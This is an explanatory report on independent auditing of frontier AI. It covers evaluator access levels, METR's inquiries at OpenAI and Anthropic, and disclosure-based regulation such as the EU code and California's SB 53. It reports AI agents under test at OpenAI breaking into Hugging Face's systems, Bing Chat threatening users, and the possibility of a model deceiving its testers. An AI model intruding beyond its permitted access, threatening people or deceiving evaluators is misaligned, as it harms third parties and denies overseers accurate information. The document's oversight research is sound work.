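By January 2026, the European Union had a code of practice that called for giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access but didn't define the term precisely. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access to clarify the term.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | queries before release, including to versions without safety training; written reasoning; ability to turn filters off | fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks words | activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any chosen goal, direct testing of filters |
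| Information | system prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, list of safeguards | detailed description of internal test methods | breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | at least 20 business days | at least 20 business days | more than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match the code's "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" standards, but concede that the code is open to interpretation. They also classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues classified it as white-box. Level 2 would therefore let auditors fine-tune a model without giving them the activations that make its weights easier to reconstruct. Charnock and colleagues consider the companies clearly able to provide this level of access.

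Outside evaluators often got less time than even the Level 1 minimum. They had about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of that minimum. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell from public information, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), written by a large group that includes Casper and staff of several evaluation organisations, describes practice as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has, usually through an interface for sending queries. A few government institutes had seen more, such as models' written reasoning and internal documents. Companies took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and could influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the evaluator published. Many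 of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out or promote such audits, so they have an interest in finding current practice inadequate, but their description fits what Charnock and colleagues found.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-level scale, based on how much confidence a reader can have in the conclusion. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

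### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers set out their terms of access in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

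The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days rather than the planned two, as OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. The agreement covered seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already published for such inquiries, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another.

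OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents' actions with the unedited reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. In the 2024 paper's terms, the investigators had extensive outside-the-box access but not even black-box access to the main model.

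For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later provided a much broader set. To check how complete the data was, the investigators took 100 random messages that agents had sent during the incident and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant activity. Le Merrer and Tredan want this kind of check for anything a platform discloses, although here OpenAI supplied both the messages and the records.

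OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, except for the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited the published report to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, whereas the private report had over a hundred. METR states that the published report notes any other removal that was important to the conclusions.

METR had asked for more before the inquiry began. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would have to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Without running the models, the three researchers could describe what the agents had done but could not test what the same model would do in other situations.

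### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The review of Anthropic's risk report was part of the same project.

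METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main estimate, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but not most of the reasons for it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and the report discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to tell readers that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

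Both inquiries largely satisfy the demand Casper and colleagues made in their 2024 paper that auditors disclose their access and methods. They had complained that year that the details of METR's close relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic were not public. Readers of the Anthropic assessment know that METR had good access, but they cannot check what METR concluded from it.

### Access and independence

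In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, while Anthropic kept the power to require certain redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does.

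Anthropic also writes that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. METR takes no payment for these assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models, worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI inquiry. It depends more on access than on money. A company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back, and other companies may decide never to invite any evaluator.

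The investigators at OpenAI were unusually frank about this pressure. METR writes that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outside investigators after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been different if OpenAI had been required to give the investigators access.

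An evaluator that works closely with a company can still criticize it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff. Anthropic gave METR deeper access later that year. But one company's tolerance of one evaluator is a weak basis for a system of audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standardizing contract terms and requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. These measures would reduce financial pressure on auditors, but auditors would still need a company's permission to examine its systems.

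The redactions also raise a disagreement over whether the public should accept conclusions without seeing the evidence. Brundage and colleagues think it often can, since investors rely on financial auditors who examine confidential accounts and publish only an opinion. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, is more doubtful. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for this kind of auditing. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers cannot develop such standards without seeing the evidence behind judgments about risk.

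The comparison with accounting is weakest here, because financial auditors apply detailed rules that other accountants know and can dispute. METR had no such rules for estimating how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

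## What has the group asked of companies and governments, and what have they adopted?

METR could report on OpenAI and Anthropic only because both companies gave it access. Since 2022, members of MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group have proposed rules that would depend less on companies' goodwill. Under these rules, a developer that hides a risk, or never looks for it, should end up worse off than one that reports it.

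### Penalty defaults

Many legal rules are defaults, which apply unless the people involved arrange something else. Lawmakers usually choose a default that most people would have wanted. A penalty default is one that the better-informed party dislikes and can escape only by revealing what it knows.

*A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation* (Yew and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) applied the idea to AI. Rui-Jie Yew, then a research assistant in the group, told MIT's technology and policy programme that the research was about creating incentives for companies to research and disclose harms their systems might cause.

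Environmental law already uses the method. Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, counts California's Proposition 65 among five American examples. Proposition 65 makes businesses warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals, unless the business can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. A business that doesn't know the risk must therefore give the warning, so it has a reason to pay for a study. If regulators had to prove the danger, the business would benefit from not knowing.

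A simplified example shows how such a rule could change an AI developer's calculation. Suppose there is a chance p that a product will cause serious harm. A developer that stayed silent would then pay L in damages, while one that had disclosed the risk and taken precautions would pay a smaller amount, C. Disclosure and precautions together cost D, partly in lost sales. The developer saves money by disclosing if

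D < p × (L − C)

If there is a 10% chance of harm, and damages are $50 million after silence but $10 million after disclosure, disclosing lowers a developer's expected damages by $4 million. A developer that would spend or lose $1 million by disclosing should therefore disclose. If the law set the same damages either way, disclosing would not lower expected damages, and silence would always be cheaper.

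If the penalty covers only harms the developer knew about, the developer can protect itself by not testing, so the penalty also has to cover harms that reasonable testing would have found. Cen and Alur's auditor shifts the burden of proof in the same way, by presuming a violation until the company produces data to clear itself.

In December 2023, the US standards agency NIST asked the public for advice on evaluating AI and on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. The agency needed the advice to carry out an executive order by President Biden (NIST, 2023). NIST's list of responses shows that Carson Ezell, one of the two main writers of the 2024 audit paper, submitted a comment on 29 January 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Apollo Research also commented. President Trump revoked the order a year later.

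### Uncertainty as a reason to regulate

By then, many opponents of AI regulation were arguing that governments should wait for better evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answered in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting can prevent that evidence from appearing. At the time, Casper was a doctoral student in the group, according to a contributor page from SCAI (2025), a Singapore conference on AI, and David Krueger was at Mila. Casper has since become an assistant professor at Harvard Kennedy School.

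The argument depends on the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register a model or write down its risks. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. They argue that it is a reason not to postpone process regulation, because the purpose of process regulation is to improve that understanding.

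They apply this to rules that take effect once a model's training exceeds a certain cost or amount of computing power. Critics object that both are poor measures of danger. A poor measure could block a harmless product if the rule bans a model from some use, but if the rule only requires registration, the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork, which the authors call "practically negligible" beside the possible risks.

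That is convincing for registration but less so for everything they count as process regulation. A rule that requires only an independent assessment before release can delay a product, since Charnock and colleagues call for at least 20 business days even at their lowest level of access.

The paper also gives reasons to distrust the existing evidence. In February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the decisions that had led to it, so outside researchers learned little from it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but models trained this way still describe groups differently in subtler ways. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster,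 and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings.

Researchers' own interests are another source of bias. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers, in which values related to performance were far more common than user rights or ethical principles.

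"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" prints three calls for more evidence with the subject blanked out, for readers to guess where each came from. One comes from congressional testimony about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing an AI bill in California. The wording is very similar, but the evidence available at the time was not. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, while nobody had comparable evidence of AI catastrophes in 2024. The comparison shows that a call for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not whether a particular call is one.

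### The dispute with Bommasani and colleagues

The most prominent academic target was *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. They wrote that policy should follow scientific understanding, and that governments should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. They proposed four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on how much risk AI adds beyond existing technology, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to circumstances.

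Casper and colleagues found these milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use. A published database of AI risks arguably met the first one before the article appeared. Casper and colleagues also criticised the article for not disclosing conflicts of interest. Five of the 17 authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI and data firms. In October 2024, Bommasani and colleagues added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name them.

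The missing disclosures were a fault, but they don't make the argument wrong. The two positions are also closer than the criticism suggests. Bommasani and colleagues reserved their high standard for highly committal policies, and a duty to register a model or report an incident may not count as one. They had also called for registration, evaluation and incident reporting, though they didn't say what regulators should do about them. The two sides still disagree about whether governments should make these measures compulsory now.

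*Pitfalls* thanks Bommasani for discussions, and the Algorithmic Alignment Group's publications include a later 2025 paper on open-weight models that Bommasani wrote with Casper, Hadfield-Menell and others. In July 2025, Bommasani and many of the same co-authors also published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science*. They argued that policy should help produce evidence as well as respond to it, which is close to the central claim of *Pitfalls*.

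### Fifteen goals

*Pitfalls* sets out 15 goals for governments that want more evidence. None depends on a judgment about which AI risks are most serious.

Two of the goals would help governments keep track of AI. Governments would set up institutes to study the technology and evaluate systems, and would require developers to register their most advanced models, including those they don't plan to release.

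Another seven would require developers to keep records of a model's intended uses and basic facts (such as its size), their own risk assessments, plans for reducing risks, monitoring after release, security measures, use of computing power, and any procedures for shutting a system down.

Five more goals would expose developers to outside scrutiny: independent risk assessments, access to documents, comparison of those documents in court, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports. The public would see redacted versions of the documents, while regulators would see the full versions. The last goal is to label AI-generated content so that investigators can trace it.

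The fifth item on the authors' list is independent risk assessment. A developer would have to get an outside party to assess its advanced systems and write a report on the assessor's access, methods and findings. The developer might also have to disclose whether it has a "safe harbor" policy, which protects outside researchers who test its products in good faith.

This turns a conclusion of the 2024 paper, which Casper and colleagues cite, into a legal duty. But the goal sets no minimum level of access. An assessor who had only sent queries could satisfy it by disclosing that, even though such access is insufficient by the 2024 paper's standard. A disclosure requirement would be easier to pass into law than a minimum level of access, and readers would at least learn how much access the assessor had.

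### Why paperwork might change behaviour

Nine of the goals require documentation. The authors expect this to make developers more careful, because the other side in a lawsuit could demand to see the documents. They call this the 7D effect, after the seven words beginning with D in its full name.

Without such requirements, discoverability has the opposite effect. If an engineer emails a supervisor about a dangerous design and someone is later hurt and sues, the email shows that the company knew. *Pitfalls* quotes legal advice warning companies about such messages, and cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the case over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, as a precedent for companies losing in court after discussing risks internally. A company that follows the advice writes less down, and may then understand its own risks less well.

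A duty to document risks removes that option. A developer that writes nothing breaks the rule, and one that honestly assesses a risk but does nothing about it creates evidence against itself. The safest course is to assess the risk and then reduce it. Letting courts compare a developer's records with its competitors' would add to the pressure, because a company that skipped a common precaution would have to explain why.

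Like a penalty default, this discourages silence, but a developer can still meet the requirement with a long, bland document that reveals almost nothing. Comparison with competitors would expose such a document only if some of them wrote better ones. An independent assessor with good access is a stronger check, because the developer doesn't write the assessor's report.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections. One is that 15 requirements would burden developers. They reply that paperwork costs much less than limits on products, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. This answers the objection for large companies, and most of the requirements apply only to the most advanced systems. But the cost of paperwork doesn't include what an auditor's findings might cost a company.

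The other objection is that process rules would lead to overreach, because the information they produce could later justify stricter rules or lawsuits. The authors concede that this happens and can hurt companies, but they reply that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society shouldn't be protected from information about what it consumes. This is a sound defence of the policy, though it also confirms that companies have a reason to oppose it.

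### The scorecard of February 2025

*Pitfalls* scores seven jurisdictions on the 15 goals. The table below adds up the scores and shows the result for independent assessment separately.

| Jurisdiction | Goals met | Partly met | Only proposed, in full or part | Absent | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 | partial |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | partial |
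| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | partial |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 | none |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | none |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | none |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | none |

The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom each received their only full mark for having an AI institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents, although the 7D effect partly depends on courts being able to do so.

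The scores measure whether a rule exists, not how well it works. The European Union got full marks for incident reporting, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" with finished AI systems in mind. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared but didn't adapt the definition, which covers outcomes such as a death, serious harm to health or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model deceived its testers without hurting anyone, that probably wouldn't count as a serious incident.

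### Two tools for better reports

*Audit Cards*, a 2025 paper by Leon Staufer, Mick Yang, Anka Reuel and Casper, proposes a standard summary to accompany each AI evaluation. It would cover who the auditors were, what they examined, their methods, their access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others could review the work. The four authors examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

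An audit card for METR's work at OpenAI could have shown readers the limits on access and publication at a glance. METR disclosed these limits in its own text, but a standard format would make it easier to compare audits and notice what an auditor had left out.

The AI Agent Index, which Casper, Ezell and others launched in February 2025, applies a similar idea to products. The Algorithmic Alignment Group lists the index among its publications. Using public information and correspondence with developers, the team documented 67 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human supervision. Developers published plenty about what their agents could do, but only about a fifth disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than a tenth reported a safety evaluation by outsiders.

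A later edition, with Staufer as lead author, looked at 30 prominent agents in more detail. The team found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers may have run tests without publishing the results, so these figures measure disclosure rather than the amount of testing, though the difference hardly matters to a customer or regulator who relies on public information.

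### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

In September 2025, Casper (2025) wrote on social media that, almost two years after the audit paper, AI companies were beginning to report internal evaluations that used fine-tuning or interpretability. Casper didn't claim that the paper had caused the change. Internal tests only partly meet the paper's demand, because Casper and colleagues wanted outsiders to have the access these methods require.

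The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring outside evaluation. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code agree to have independent evaluators test those models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which need not be white-box.

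Signing the code is formally voluntary, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, the European Commission has said that for companies that sign, enforcement will focus on whether they keep to it. A signatory's promise to use outside evaluators therefore has some legal weight. Signatories send full reports on their models to the Commission's AI Office, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. *Pitfalls* sets a similar goal of full documents for regulators and redacted ones for the public, but the code requires companies to publish less.

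In California, by contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill that members of Congress had opposed in their letter, in 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The bill would have required yearly independent audits. It would also have imposed substantive regulation by barring developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

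In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which consists almost entirely of process rules. Casper called the signing "a monumental milestone for AI governance". The law is binding, and the largest developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including their security practices, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employees who report dangers. These provisions match several goals in *Pitfalls*, but laws seldom cite research, and the resemblance doesn't prove that the group influenced this one.

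SB 53 does much less about independent assessment. It requires large developers to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to involve any, and it doesn't specify what level of access evaluators should get. An earlier version would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

The law has stronger requirements for record-keeping. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they generally have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If a disaster led to a lawsuit in that time, a court might order the developer to hand over the unredacted version.
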